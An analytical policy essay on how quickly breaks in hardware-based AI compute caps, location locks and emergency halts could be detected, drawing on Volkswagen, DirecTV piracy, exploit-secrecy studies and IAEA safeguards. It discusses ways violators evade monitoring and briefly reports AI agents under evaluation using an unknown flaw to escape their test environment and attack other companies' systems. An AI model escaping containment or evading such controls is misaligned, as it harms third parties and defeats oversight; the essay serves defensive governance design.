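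The cards' failure was easy to discover because people sold altered ones openly. Sellers advertised on websites and in classified papers, and some took stands at electronics trade shows. One website, the Pirate Den, had more than 100,000 members. In September 1998 the US Customs Service opened an investigation after seizures of cards smuggled from Canada rose sharply. The US Department of Justice's *Undercover Customs Operation Results in Charges and Pleas* (2000) describes how agents then set up their own online shop. By June 1999 they had sold 3,195 counterfeit cards to dealers and 382 to individuals. In July DirecTV disabled all of them by satellite, along with most other pirated versions it knew of.

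DirecTV could disable altered cards without knowing where they were. Its engineers studied seized cards, worked out how altered cards differed from genuine ones, and broadcast a signal that disabled only the altered ones. Pirates responded by making their cards block new code. DirecTV then began sending small pieces of data to all H cards and reprogrammed the receivers to reject any card that lacked them, which forced the pirates to accept the data. After 63 updates, the pieces formed a complete program. DirecTV triggered it on 21 January 2001, a week before the Super Bowl, and the altered cards stopped working.

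Next TV's *DirecTV Drops Bomb Before the Big Game* reported that the Pirate Den estimated the strike hit 75 to 80% of altered cards. The effect did not last, as dozens of websites were soon selling repairs. Pirates who used a computer to imitate a card had reportedly escaped the strike altogether. DirecTV's spokesman called such strikes a short-term solution.

The company needed paper records to find the people behind the cards. In 2001 it obtained the shipping records of a mailing firm that had sent out devices for several sellers. By March 2005 it claimed to have sued more than 24,000 individuals, a figure quoted in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *DIRECTV, Inc. v. Bonilla* (2005). Out-Law, citing the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, reports that DirecTV had also sent over 170,000 letters demanding payment.

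A sales record shows who bought a device but not what they did with it. The judge in the California case thought some people whom DirecTV had named by mistake had probably paid a few thousand dollars to avoid a trial. In August 2005 a federal appeals court rejected DirecTV's claim that a computer consultant had intercepted its signal. Higginbotham (2005), in *DIRECTV Inc. v. Robson*, wrote for the court that evidence of buying and possessing such devices was not enough to prove that someone had used them.

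DirecTV did better when it had more evidence of a user's activity. In *DIRECTV, Inc. v. Turner* (2006), the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas inferred that a man who had bought four devices and joined several piracy websites had used what he bought. He bought his first device in September 2000 and DirecTV sent him its first letter in September 2002, which gives a rough detection lag of two years for one user. He bought pirate software support twice more after the letter.

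Nobody established how many people were using altered cards. The Register reported that the January 2001 strike disabled "thousands" of cards, while Keough reported "hundreds of thousands". The publisher of a satellite-industry magazine estimated that 500,000 people in the United States and Canada were watching without paying. If he was right, DirecTV's 24,000 lawsuits covered fewer than 5% of them.

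Hackers had compromised all three earlier generations of the company's cards, so it eventually replaced them, mailing out more than 15 million fourth-generation cards. Next TV's *Pirate-Hit DirecTV Swaps Cards Again* put the cost of the exchange at "several tens of millions of dollars", or less than $10 per card.

### The lags side by side

The table separates Nvidia's own mistake from the later work of outside programmers, because the two failures came to light differently.

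| Case | Devices | Failure began | Flaw became known | Extent became known | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's faulty driver | RTX 3060 cards; no public count | February or March 2021 | 15 March 2021 | Affected model at once; number of users never | News sites tested the driver |
| Outside software against Nvidia's revised limit | Most RTX 30 cards; no reliable count | First private use unknown | August 2021 (partial), 7 May 2022 (full) | Affected models by 19 May 2022; number of users never | Developers advertised it |
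| Volkswagen | About 11 million cars | 2008 | March 2014 (discrepancy), September 2015 (cause) | September to November 2015 | Independent road tests |
| DirecTV's H card | About 9 million subscribers; perhaps 500,000 people using altered cards of any type | About 1997 | By September 1998 at the latest | Never; lawsuits against 24,000 alleged users by 2005 | Open sales, border seizures and sellers' records |

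The flaws took from weeks to about six years to become known, or seven years counting to Volkswagen's admission. The column on extent matters more to a chip regulator. Volkswagen's cheating was in every car of the affected types, so a list of those models was enough to identify every violation. Owners of the graphics cards and satellite cards each decided whether to break the rule, so a list of vulnerable models did not show who had broken it. A regulator who learned of a flaw in a compute cap would usually know only which chips were vulnerable, not which owners had exploited it, unless the chipmaker had planted the flaw.

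### How far the cases carry over to AI chips

Most of the short lags in the table occurred because somebody gained from publicity. NiceHash wanted people to run its software, and the card sellers needed customers. A laboratory or state that had broken a training cap would want to keep quiet, as Volkswagen did, and Volkswagen's secret lasted the longest. One case can't establish a rule, but of the three, Volkswagen's motive is the closest to that of a laboratory or state hiding a violation.

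A chip exploit could also involve far fewer people. Hundreds of thousands of DirecTV's viewers may have used altered cards, which they bought from dealers who sent goods by post and across a border, and every sale was a chance for someone to notice. A laboratory with 10,000 chips in its own data centre would not need to buy or ship anything illegal once it had the exploit. A few of its staff would know, and one of them might talk. The Volkswagen case is discouraging on this point, because the Justice Department alleges that engineers explained the software to senior managers in July 2012 and that the managers encouraged them to keep hiding it. Regulators credit the road tests with raising the alarm, and the results of those tests appeared almost two years after that meeting.

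Anyone could also borrow a Passat and measure its exhaust, or buy an RTX 3060 and measure its speed. A researcher could buy an AI chip and test it for a suspected flaw, but that would not show whether another owner was exploiting the flaw in a closed data center. From outside, a forbidden training run might look much like a permitted one, since both draw a great deal of power for weeks. Detecting it would probably require getting inside the building or obtaining records from it. Even then, an inspector would face the problem the EPA had with Volkswagen, because a device can be programmed to comply whenever it detects a familiar test.

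DirecTV's strikes against altered cards are the most encouraging precedent for silent enforcement. The company disabled most of the cards at once without learning who held them, and a chipmaker might hope to repair a broken cap in a similar way by broadcasting a firmware update. But DirecTV had two advantages that a chip regulator might lack. It could study seized cards, whereas a regulator would have no sample of an exploit that its holder kept private. The pirates also had to keep receiving the broadcast that carried the countermeasures, because it carried the television programmes too. The owner of an AI chip can train a model without receiving anything from the regulator. An expiring licence would restore some of that dependence, unless the flaw had also defeated the licence check.

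Replacing AI chips would also be harder than replacing DirecTV's cards. DirecTV could afford to send every customer a new card because each cost less than $10. Baker and colleagues assume that an H100 costs $30,000, so replacing 10,000 of them would cost $300 million, and a violator would not want to hand them over.

The table includes only failures that someone found. It would omit a mining program that its author never shared, or an engine whose software no road test caught. The known cases therefore probably understate the typical lag, and Volkswagen's seven years is not an upper limit. Exploits whose holders tried to keep them secret would be better evidence for a compute rule.

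## Estimating how long a break would go unseen

Some private groups look for software flaws to keep secret and sell exploits for them to governments. Their records are better evidence about a hidden break in a compute rule than a mining program that its makers advertised. But these records cover only part of the time a regulator needs to estimate, so a designer first has to separate the stages of a break.

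### The stages of a break

The table follows one flaw from the first sale of a faulty chip to the point where the regulator knows which chips have it.

| Stage | Does it count towards the detection lag? | What the regulator can date if the chips are silent |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw exists, but nobody has found it | No, because nobody can use it | Its start, in hindsight, from sales records |
| Someone has found it and holds it privately | Yes, from the first use | Neither the discovery nor the first use |
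| The flaw is public, but its users are unknown | Yes, for each user until the regulator learns of that use | The publication, but nobody's use |
| The regulator knows which chips are affected | Yes, for each user until the regulator learns of that use | The list of chips, but nobody's use |

Suppose a chip goes on sale in January 2027 with a flaw in its FLOP counter. A laboratory finds the flaw in March 2029 and starts a forbidden training run that June. An academic publishes the same flaw in June 2031, the maker lists the affected chips in August, and an inspector finds records of the run in February 2032. By then the chip has been on sale for about five years, but the detection lag is two years and eight months, measured from the start of the run to the discovery of its records.

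Before the inspector's visit, the regulator could date only the sale, the publication and the maker's list. It could not tell whether someone had been using the flaw for two years or nobody had used it. If no inspector had come, the lag would have continued indefinitely.

### RAND's records of secret exploits

RAND researchers Ablon and Bogart (2017) obtained the records of a group that kept its exploits private. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, they call the group BUSBY and analyse 207 of its exploits from 2002 to 2016. By March 2016, others had disclosed the flaws behind 75 of them, while 79 still relied on flaws unknown to the public. BUSBY had disclosed 8, software revisions had removed 21 without anyone announcing a flaw, and the status of the other 24 was uncertain.

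To estimate how long an exploit stays secret, the researchers took the 127 exploits that had a recorded discovery date and were either still secret or disclosed by outsiders. Many were still secret when the study ended, so averaging only the finished lifetimes would have given too low a figure. They instead used survival analysis, which medical trials use when some patients are still alive at the end. They estimated an average life of 6.9 years (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 8.8 years). A quarter of the exploits lasted less than about a year and a half, and a quarter lasted more than nine and a half years.

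Ablon and Bogart also report that outsiders disclosed about 5.7% of the stockpile in a typical year and 0.87% in a typical 90 days. The average life of 6.9 years implies a higher rate, about 13.5% a year, if exploits become public at a constant rate. But the 5.7% is a median of yearly percentages that varied widely, and the stockpile it describes included exploits that the survival analysis left out. A designer should work with both annual rates.

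Both figures come from a single group's data, which end in 2016. The researchers warn that the records may not represent firmware or hardware, and they had to omit an estimated 20 to 30 recent exploits because of current operations. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* quotes Brown, a practitioner at the exploit supplier Exodus, who put the average life closer to one year and the maximum at three years.

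RAND measured how often secret flaws became public. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* objects that critics of government secrecy care more about how often an adversary finds the same flaw and also keeps it secret. RAND's measure is the right one for a regulator waiting for publication, but it leaves out cases where a second laboratory independently finds the flaw and secretly uses it too.

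The study's interviews may matter more for chips than its percentages. Exploit developers said most of their exploits stopped working because the software's maker happened to revise the code, and less often because another researcher found the flaw. None believed that a customer's use of an exploit had exposed it, although customers rarely tell developers how they use what they buy.

A spy loses an exploit when the target installs revised software, but the owner of an AI chip can often keep the old version. A private exploit against a chip rule could therefore stay useful for longer than BUSBY's did.

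### Flaws that two people reported

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found higher rates using a different measure, which was how often a second person independently reports a flaw that someone has already reported to the software's maker. It examined 2,679 mostly serious flaws in four open-source products and found duplicate reports for 12.7% of them. The rate was 3.5% for OpenSSL, an encryption library, 10.8% for Google's Chrome browser, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android.

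These figures are from the October 2017 revision. The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* gives the July version's range of 15% to 20%, which wrongly counted some duplicates that Google's own testing software generated.

Second reports tended to come early. For Android, 13.9% of flaws had a second report within a month, 20.2% within three months, and only 21.9% within a year. Part of this levelling off is probably due to the method, since people have little reason to report a flaw after a fix is public. It may also mean that some flaws are so easy to find that several people find them at about the same time, while the rest stay hidden for a long time.

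Herr and colleagues reject RAND's finding that fewer than 1% of flaws become public within 90 days. Much of the gap comes from whose flaws each study counted. BUSBY kept flaws that were useful for attacks, whereas the duplicates that Herr and colleagues counted came from people who wanted to report flaws to the maker, often for a reward. Someone holding an exploit against a compute cap would behave more like BUSBY. How quickly outsiders would find the same flaw depends on how many people examine AI-chip firmware, which is probably far fewer than examine a web browser.

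### The chance that an exploit stays private

If outsiders publish a fraction r of private flaws each year at a steady rate, the chance that a flaw stays private for t days is (1 − r)^(t/365). At 5.7% a year, a flaw has a 98.6% chance of staying private for 90 days, or 0.943^(90/365). The table repeats the calculation for faster rates, two of which are assumptions.

| Basis | Published within a year | Still private after 90 days | Still private after a year |
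|---|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart, yearly figure | 5.7% | 98.6% | 94.3% |
| Ablon and Bogart, average life of 6.9 years | 13.5% | 96.5% | 86.5% |
| Herr and colleagues, Android | 21.9% | 94.1% | 78.1% |
| Assumed rate | 50% | 84.3% | 50% |
| Brown's average life of one year | 63.2% | 78.1% | 36.8% |
| Assumed rate | 90% | 56.7% | 10% |

The formula overstates secrecy when most rediscovery happens early. It gives an Android flaw a 94.1% chance of going 90 days without a second report. Most flaws did go three months without one, but the observed share was 79.8%, lower than the formula gives even for an assumed rediscovery rate of 50% a year.

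A regulator that relied on publication alone would have a 90% chance of hearing about a flaw within 90 days only if private exploits lasted an average of 39 days or less. RAND's average is more than 60 times as long.

The holder may also have a spare exploit. Ablon and Bogart suggest that attackers need only a few in reserve because exploits last so long. If two independent exploits each have a 50% chance of becoming public each year, the chance that both become public within 90 days is about 2.5%.

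All these figures concern knowledge of the flaw. Publication would not show who had used it, so waiting for publication would not detect violations, even if rediscovery becomes much faster than it was in 2017.

One older figure is closer to the detection lag because it concerns exploits in use. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the American standards agency NIST and two universities, cites a finding that attacks using undisclosed flaws lasted 312 days on average before disclosure. That average can include only attacks that somebody eventually noticed. It also comes from ordinary computers, whose owners want to find intruders, unlike the owner of a chip with a broken cap.

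### What AI has changed so far

AI systems can now do much of the work of finding flaws. Lbath and colleagues reviewed published claims and concluded that by October 2025 AI agents could find, confirm and repair flaws in real software without human help. Within months, models that anyone can download matched them at finding and confirming flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious flaws, almost always without human intervention, and the company limited access to the model to selected partners. In July, agents that OpenAI was evaluating used a previously unknown flaw to leave their test environment and attack other companies' systems.

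Lbath and colleagues then looked for the effects in more than 300,000 public records of flaws. The number of flaws disclosed more than doubled in 2026. Reports of severe flaws that had been in widely used code for a decade or more became several times more common. But the time from report to fix and the time from disclosure to attack have not changed noticeably so far.

This suggests that old flaws are more likely to be discovered now than when BUSBY was collecting them. It doesn't give a new rediscovery rate, because nobody knows how many of the newly disclosed flaws someone already held in secret. If RAND's yearly figure also doubled, to 11.4%, a private exploit would still have a 97.1% chance of lasting 90 days.

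*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence on rediscovery. It tested whether ten cheaper models could find 95 publicly disclosed flaws that had already been found by the system of AISLE, a company that uses AI to find flaws. Each model made four attempts at each flaw with a short AI-written briefing on the code and four without one. The best model found 65 flaws in four attempts per flaw, and the ten models together found 85 over all their attempts. Three inexpensive models, splitting twelve attempts per flaw among them, found 70 for a total of $66.

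At those prices, a flaw that one AI system has found may soon be found by another. But each model was told which files to examine, typically about 900 lines of code, which made the search much easier. All 95 flaws were also ones that an AI system had already found, so the results provide little evidence about harder ones.

Whether this helps the regulator depends on who searches first. A chipmaker has the source code and can search it for flaws before production, when it can still fix even the boot code. It can repeat the search with little effort whenever a better model comes out. Finding flaws is harder for an attacker who has only the finished firmware.

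Attackers also have advantages. They need only one usable flaw, while the maker has to find them all, and better models will keep finding flaws in chips already sold. Defenders must also repair the flaws they find. Pesoli and Errico (2026) argue in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* that the bottleneck now includes checking reports and producing and shipping repairs, especially in open-source projects, where the number of reports can grow much faster than the maintainers' capacity. Simecek and colleagues give a sense of the load, since their models produced three or four separate findings for every known flaw they rediscovered.

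A published fix can help an attacker, because comparing the old and new code shows where the flaw was. Lbath and colleagues report that AI laboratories warn of exploits appearing within hours of a fix. Most computer users can respond by updating quickly, but a dishonest chip owner would not install the update.

AI developers have the most reason to break a training cap, and some of them have the best flaw-finding models. If a developer keeps its strongest model to itself, the chipmaker and the regulator may be searching for flaws with a weaker one. Giving the chipmaker access to the stronger model before production would reduce this disadvantage, but it would not help with chips already sold.

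On balance, AI seems likely to help defenders most before a chip goes into production, and to help a dishonest owner most afterwards.

### What the data show about chip firmware

There is little evidence on chips themselves. Herr and colleagues mention one relevant case, in which an outside researcher and Qualcomm's own staff both found a flaw in the protected part of Qualcomm's phone chips, where sensitive code runs. Two parties can therefore independently find the same flaw in a chip's security software, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often this happens.

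The AISLE test covered web applications and widely used server and encryption software, but no chip firmware. The typical model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript, a language for web pages, and 31% of those in C. Nine of the eleven flaws that every model missed when given the briefing were in C. Chip firmware is often written in C or similar languages, so cheap models may do worse on it than the overall results suggest.

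AI agents have already found serious flaws in the chip-security code of Caliptra, an open-source root of trust. Their search doesn't show how soon a second searcher would find the same flaws, and closed firmware on a commercial AI chip might be much harder to search than Caliptra's open code.

A designer therefore has no measured rediscovery rate to use for an AI chip. The safer course is to assume that a private exploit will stay private for as long as its holder needs it. The detection lag then depends on how soon a check would reveal the exploit's use, and it has no upper limit if there is no such check.

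## Setting the longest tolerable detection lag

Before choosing a check, a designer has to decide how quickly it must reveal a break. A regulator that learns of a forbidden training run can still prevent the harm if it has time to stop the run before it finishes. The longest acceptable delay follows from two estimates:

tolerable lag = time the violator needs to do the harm − time the regulator needs to stop it

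The longest tolerable detection lag is the time a violator needs to finish its run, counted from the first use of the break, minus the time the regulator needs to stop the run after learning of that use. The regulator's time includes confirming the report, reaching a decision and shutting down the chips. If a run takes 100 days and stopping it takes 30, the regulator must learn of it by day 70. If the run takes only 20 days, the tolerable lag is negative, so the regulator would be too late even if it heard about the run on the first day.

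### How nuclear inspectors set their deadlines

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites to detect any state that diverts material to make a bomb. The document that sets out its inspection duties calls for "timely detection" without defining "timely". According to Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group of technical experts proposed values in 1977 for how much missing material matters, how soon inspectors should detect the loss, how likely they should be to detect it, and how often they could tolerate a false alarm. The group offered these values as provisional guidelines, not requirements.

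The amount that matters is roughly what a state would need for one bomb, such as 8 kg of plutonium. The deadline depends on the form of the material. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary defines conversion time as the time needed to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb, and says that detection time should roughly match it. The agency's goals were as follows:

| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
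|---|---|---|
| Unirradiated direct-use material, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| Unirradiated direct-use material, in compounds or fresh fuel | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| Irradiated direct-use material, such as plutonium in spent fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Indirect-use material, such as low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

Direct-use material can be used to make a bomb without further enrichment or time in a reactor. Irradiated material takes longer to process because it contains radioactive by-products.

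The conversion times assume that the state has already built its secret workshops, practised with substitute materials and finished the other parts of the bomb. A chip regulator should be equally cautious and assume that a laboratory has tested its code, prepared its data and connected its chips before first using the break.

The 2022 edition of the IAEA's glossary keeps the conversion times but redefines detection time as an estimate of the time available to detect a step on the path to a weapon. It also describes inspection plans that the agency tailors to each state. This shift is partly due to cost. Roberts writes in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows* that the agency lacks the resources to meet its deadlines everywhere, and that the calculations cover hundreds of very low-risk facilities. A chip regulator could similarly save effort by setting a longer detection deadline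 for an owner of 1,000 chips than for an owner of 100,000.

The IAEA's goals leave out the second half of the formula, the time it takes to stop a violator, and depend only on how fast the violator can work. Cochran accepts the estimate of 7–10 days for metal, and calculates that in 1945 the United States made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. But he is puzzled that the detection goal is a month, by which time the parts could have been ready for weeks. Even a ten-day goal would be too long, since the agency's staff would still have to report to its board, and the board to the UN Security Council, before diplomatic pressure could begin. If these steps took 90 days, the tolerable lag for metal would be minus 80 days.

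Sokolski (2025), in *IAEA Inspections and Safegaurds*, reaches the same conclusion for metal and for fresh fuel containing plutonium, saying timely detection "is not possible". The two sources are not fully independent, because Cochran presented his paper at a conference co-hosted by the think tank that Sokolski directs. But the standard they apply is common, and Harvard's Belfer Center also describes effective safeguards as those that detect major violations in time for preventive action.

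Gilinsky and Sokolski, in *Is the IAEA’s Safeguards Strategic Plan Sufficient?*, propose using "safeguarding" for inspections that detect a diversion early enough for others to intervene, and "monitoring" for those that reveal it only afterwards. They want the IAEA to keep inspecting plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium, but to stop claiming that these inspections can give timely warning. Sokolski adds that places the IAEA can only monitor should have physical security similar to that of military sites. Similarly, if the tolerable lag for a chip rule is zero or negative, a check may still support punishment, but the regulator needs stronger prevention.

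A check also has to deliver its findings on time. Sokolski, citing an internal IAEA audit from 2005, reports that cameras at inspected sites had blacked out for more than 30 hours on 12 occasions over six years. The agency found out only when inspectors collected the recordings, which they did every 90 days. Even a camera that runs all day cannot meet a one-month detection goal if nobody sees its recordings for three months. The same is true of an on-chip counter that an inspector reads once a quarter.

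### Where chips differ from nuclear material

The IAEA's conversion times did not change between the 2001 and 2022 glossaries, because the work of turning plutonium into bomb parts stays much the same. The length of a training run is less stable because it depends on how many chips the violator has and how fast they are, and both can change within a year.

Enrichment plants are a closer comparison because greater capacity shortens the time available for detection there too. Goldston, Walker and Glaser considered a large commercial plant whose operator reconfigures one unit, an eighth of its capacity, to make weapons-usable uranium. They calculated that, with ten days' prior output of low-enriched uranium and a continuing supply from the rest of the plant, the unit could produce enough for 17 bombs a month, or about one every two days. They conclude that unattended instruments could detect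 the change quickly. Periodic visits might come too late, and they would face the same difficulty with a training run on 100,000 chips.

Missing nuclear material also leaves a gap in the accounts, which an inspector might find months later. A chip used in a forbidden run leaves no such gap, because it is still in its rack. The forbidden run resembles what the IAEA calls misuse, such as secretly producing plutonium in a reactor that inspectors know about. Misuse can be hard to detect even when inspectors visit regularly. Cochran quotes a review by Marvin Miller that found inspectors at the time could not tell whether an enrichment plant was making more low-enriched uranium than its operator declared.

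The point at which detection comes too late also differs between bombs and AI models. Somebody could in principle seize a finished bomb, but the owner of a trained model can copy the file to another site. Shutting down the chips a day after the training run ends would leave the violator with the model.

Nuclear deadlines also rely on the violator giving way under pressure. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* argues that timely warning doesn't apply directly to terrorist groups, which are immune to political pressure and may evade capture. For chips, the important difference is whether the regulator can reach the data centre. A government may be able to cut power to a domestic one within days. If a rival state refuses entry and ignores protests, the time needed to stop it has no upper limit, so no check is fast enough.

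### How long a forbidden training run takes

For a training cap, the designer can calculate the violator's time:

days = total FLOP / (chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × 86,400)

A day has 86,400 seconds. Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves, and it is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data.

The table assumes a training run of 10^26 FLOP, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act, at 40% utilisation. The first three rows use a round figure of 10^15 FLOP per second per chip, close to the rated speed of Nvidia's H100 for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. The other rows use the rated speed of Nvidia's newer B200, about 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second for the same arithmetic.

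| Chips | FLOP per second per chip | Length of run | Tolerable lag if stopping takes 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10^15 | 289 days | 259 days |
| 20,000 | 10^15 | 145 days | 115 days |
| 100,000 | 10^15 | 29 days | None |
| 10,000 B200 | 2.25 × 10^15 | 129 days | 99 days |
| 20,000 B200 | 2.25 × 10^15 | 64 days | 34 days |
| 100,000 B200 | 2.25 × 10^15 | 13 days | None |

With 10,000 of the slower chips, a check that reliably revealed a failure within eight months would be fast enough. With 100,000, the run would end a day before the regulator could stop it, even if the regulator knew from the start. Detection could not replace prevention in that case, so the regulator would have to make the rule much harder to break, respond faster, or stop anyone from assembling so many chips. If it cut its response time to a week, the tolerable lag would be 22 days for the slower chips and 6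 days for the B200s.

A regulator can also use the formula to find how many chips to allow for a given detection lag. Suppose the fastest check the regulator can afford takes 60 days to reveal a violation, and stopping the run takes another 30. The run must then last at least 90 days, which limits it to about 32,000 of the slower chips or 14,000 B200s. The regulator could cap the number of chips one owner may connect at that level.

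The formula should use the largest number of chips that one violator could run together, which is usually smaller than the number that a flaw would free. Larger clusters are a concern only because a class break is possible. Aarne and Petrie (2025) point out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* that an attacker who wants to evade rules on AI development has to compromise many chips. An attack that someone has to repeat by hand on each chip is unlikely to reach that scale.

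Chip makers often advertise a speed that assumes the chip can skip half of the calculations, which doubles the figure. The B200 does 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit, so a developer who could train in 8-bit without spoiling the model might halve the times in the table.

The 40% utilisation is also an assumption. At 60%, the run on 10,000 of the slower chips would take 193 days instead of 289. Estimating the best utilisation a given cluster could reach is an open research problem in verification, according to Baker and colleagues. Until someone solves it, a designer should use the highest figure that a skilled laboratory could plausibly achieve.

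### Where the violator's time starts

The table counts from the start of the run. This is correct for a flaw that makes the FLOP counter read too low, because the violator has to use such a flaw from the start or the counter will record the true total.

Some flaws only prevent a chip from halting at its limit, so a violator can train legally up to the cap before exploiting one. Suppose the cap is 10^26 FLOP and a model becomes dangerous just above it. The harm then comes almost immediately after the first use of the exploit, and the regulator has no time to act, even if the run has lasted months.

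The designer can leave time for detection and response by setting the cap below the level that seems dangerous. If the cap were 5 × 10^25 FLOP and the danger began at 10^26, a violator would have half the run left when it broke the rule. The second half would take 145 days on 10,000 of the slower chips and 72 days on 20,000. If the response took 30 days, the tolerable lags would be 115 and 42 days. But a lower cap also forbids runs that may be harmless.

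A violator might also go slowly. The IAEA distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a bomb's worth of material at once, from protracted diversion, in which it takes a little at a time. A laboratory could likewise hide a forbidden run among permitted jobs. If it gave the run a tenth of its time on 10,000 chips, the run would last almost eight years. A detection deadline short enough for the fastest run is also short enough for a slower one, but the check must be sensitive enough to detect a run that uses a small share of the chips' time.

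### When the required compute falls

A serious objection to the calculation is that the FLOP needed to do harm falls as better training methods let developers reach a given level of ability with less computation. The table shows how long the run takes on chips of 10^15 FLOP per second when the requirement halves, and then halves again.

| Chips | 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
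| 10,000 | 289 days | 145 days | 72 days |
| 20,000 | 145 days | 72 days | 36 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 14 days | 7 days |

Each halving of the required FLOP halves the time the violator needs, but it shrinks the tolerable lag by more than half because the regulator still needs the same time to respond. With 20,000 chips and a 30-day response, the tolerable lag falls from 115 days to 42 after one halving and to 6 after two. Faster chips shorten it further. With 20,000 B200s, a single halving leaves a run of 32 days and a tolerable lag of 2 days.

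This could defeat a rule before it takes full effect. Suppose the requirement halves every year from January 2027. A run on 10,000 of the slower chips would then take less than 30 days by spring 2030. But on the Center for a New American Security's development estimates, a programme starting in January 2027 would not have rule-enforcing chips in wide use until mid-2032 at the earliest. A designer should therefore calculate the tolerable lag for the years in which the chips will be working, and recalculate it as methods improve.

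The compute a violator needs can also rise, depending on the harm the cap is meant to prevent. Ansari reports that the compute used for frontier models has doubled about every six months. If a cap is meant to stop one state from overtaking its rivals, a violator has to keep up with the frontier. After a year at that pace, it would need four times as much compute, so the same 10,000 chips would take more than three years. But if the cap is meant to prevent a particular ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, the violator doesn't have to keep up with the frontier, and the compute it needs falls. A cap meant to do both needs the shorter of the two deadlines.

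A related objection is that the threshold may never have matched the danger. Baker and colleagues concede that proving a model used fewer operations than the limit does not show that the limit addresses the underlying risk. Ansari mentions several ways around a threshold, including fine-tuning an existing model and distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Either may need far less compute than training from scratch. A laboratory that used them could cause the harm without exceeding the cap, so checking the cap faster would not help.

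Cochran raises a similar problem with the IAEA's figures, arguing that the amounts of plutonium and highly enriched uranium the agency treats as enough for a bomb should be about eight times smaller. He notes that smaller amounts could significantly change the conversion times. If the estimate of how much compute is dangerous were also eight times too high, a run on 10,000 of the slower chips would take 36 days instead of 289. With a 30-day response, the longest tolerable lag would then be 6 days.

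These objections weaken the case for a compute cap more than they weaken the method for setting a detection deadline. The formula works with any estimate of the FLOP required, but that estimate should be based on the compute needed to cause the harm, not on the legal threshold. When experts disagree, the designer should use the lowest estimate that seems credible, because one that is too high would make a slow check look adequate.

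### Diverted chips and emergency halts

Training runs have a finish line, but some of the other harms that chip rules are meant to prevent do not.

| Purpose of the rule | How the harm develops | What sets the tolerable lag |
|---|---|---|
| Cap training compute | Mostly when the run finishes | Length of the run, minus the time to stop it |
| Keep chips out of forbidden places | Gradually, for as long as the chips run | The amount of forbidden use that the regulator will accept, minus the time to stop it |
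| Halt chips in an emergency | Within hours | Hours, minus the time to cut the power |

A location lock is meant to stop smugglers from supplying a forbidden buyer. If someone defeats it, each diverted chip does some useful work for the buyer every day. No single date separates success from failure, so the regulator has to decide how much use it can accept. It can express this in chip-days, where one chip-day is one chip running for one day:

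tolerable lag = acceptable chip-days / diverted chips − time to stop them

If the limit is 90,000 chip-days and the buyer has 1,000 chips, the regulator has 90 days to detect and stop the diversion. If its response takes 30 days, it must detect the diversion within 60. Missing this deadline is less serious than missing the end of a training run, because stopping the diversion late still prevents 1,000 chip-days of use for each day it would have continued.

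If the smuggling continues, doubling the detection lag can almost quadruple the harm. Suppose 100 chips arrive at the start of every month and all keep running. They will have done 7,800 chip-months of work after one year and 30,000 after two. Buyers may also build secret data centres from diverted devices, which Aarne and Petrie include among the attacks a regulator would have to detect. Once a buyer has enough chips for a forbidden training run, the deadline for a training cap also applies, and the regulator may not know when the run began.

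An emergency order leaves the least time to detect a failure. Ansari describes a proposal by Ramiah and colleagues for a "Global Compute Pause Button", which would rely on FLOP caps, offline licences and chip registries. A government might want to use something like it if AI agents were attacking computer networks, as agents that OpenAI was evaluating did in July 2026. If serious damage would take 12 hours and cutting the power to a site takes 4, the tolerable lag is 8 hours. Inspectors might not reach the building by then. Silent chips would send no confirmation that they had stopped, and a pause that worked by withholding licences would take effect only when the current ones expired.

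The violator could also prepare for an emergency order years in advance by installing an exploit that makes the chips ignore a halt, then running them normally. The exploit would have no effect until the order arrived, so there would be no forbidden activity to detect beforehand. The regulator would have to test the chips before an emergency by ordering a halt and checking from outside, for instance with the site's electricity meter, that they stop.

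## Adding expiring licences and check-ins

Once a regulator knows how soon it must learn of a break, it can require chips to send regular signals, such as requests to renew an expiring licence, signed firmware reports, or replies to location servers. Any of these would show fairly quickly that a chip had disappeared, but they are much worse at showing that a chip still in its rack no longer obeys its rule.

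### How an offline licence works

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version that a chipmaker could install on existing chips through a firmware update. The licence is a small file that identifies one chip, limits how much work it can do and carries the regulator's digital signature. The regulator signs with a private key, and the chip checks the signature with a matching public key, which cannot be used to create signatures. Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. At an assumed 1.7 billion cycles a second, it would last just under a week.

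The design also has to stop an owner from using one licence twice. One way is to use the exchange from Petrie's off-switch, but run it once for the whole chip instead of once for each security block. The chip puts a one-time random number in its request, and the regulator signs a licence valid only for that number, so an old licence fails. If the chip has no network connection, the owner can carry requests and licences on a storage device. The chip's allowance falls as the chip works, and when the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops until it receives a new licence.

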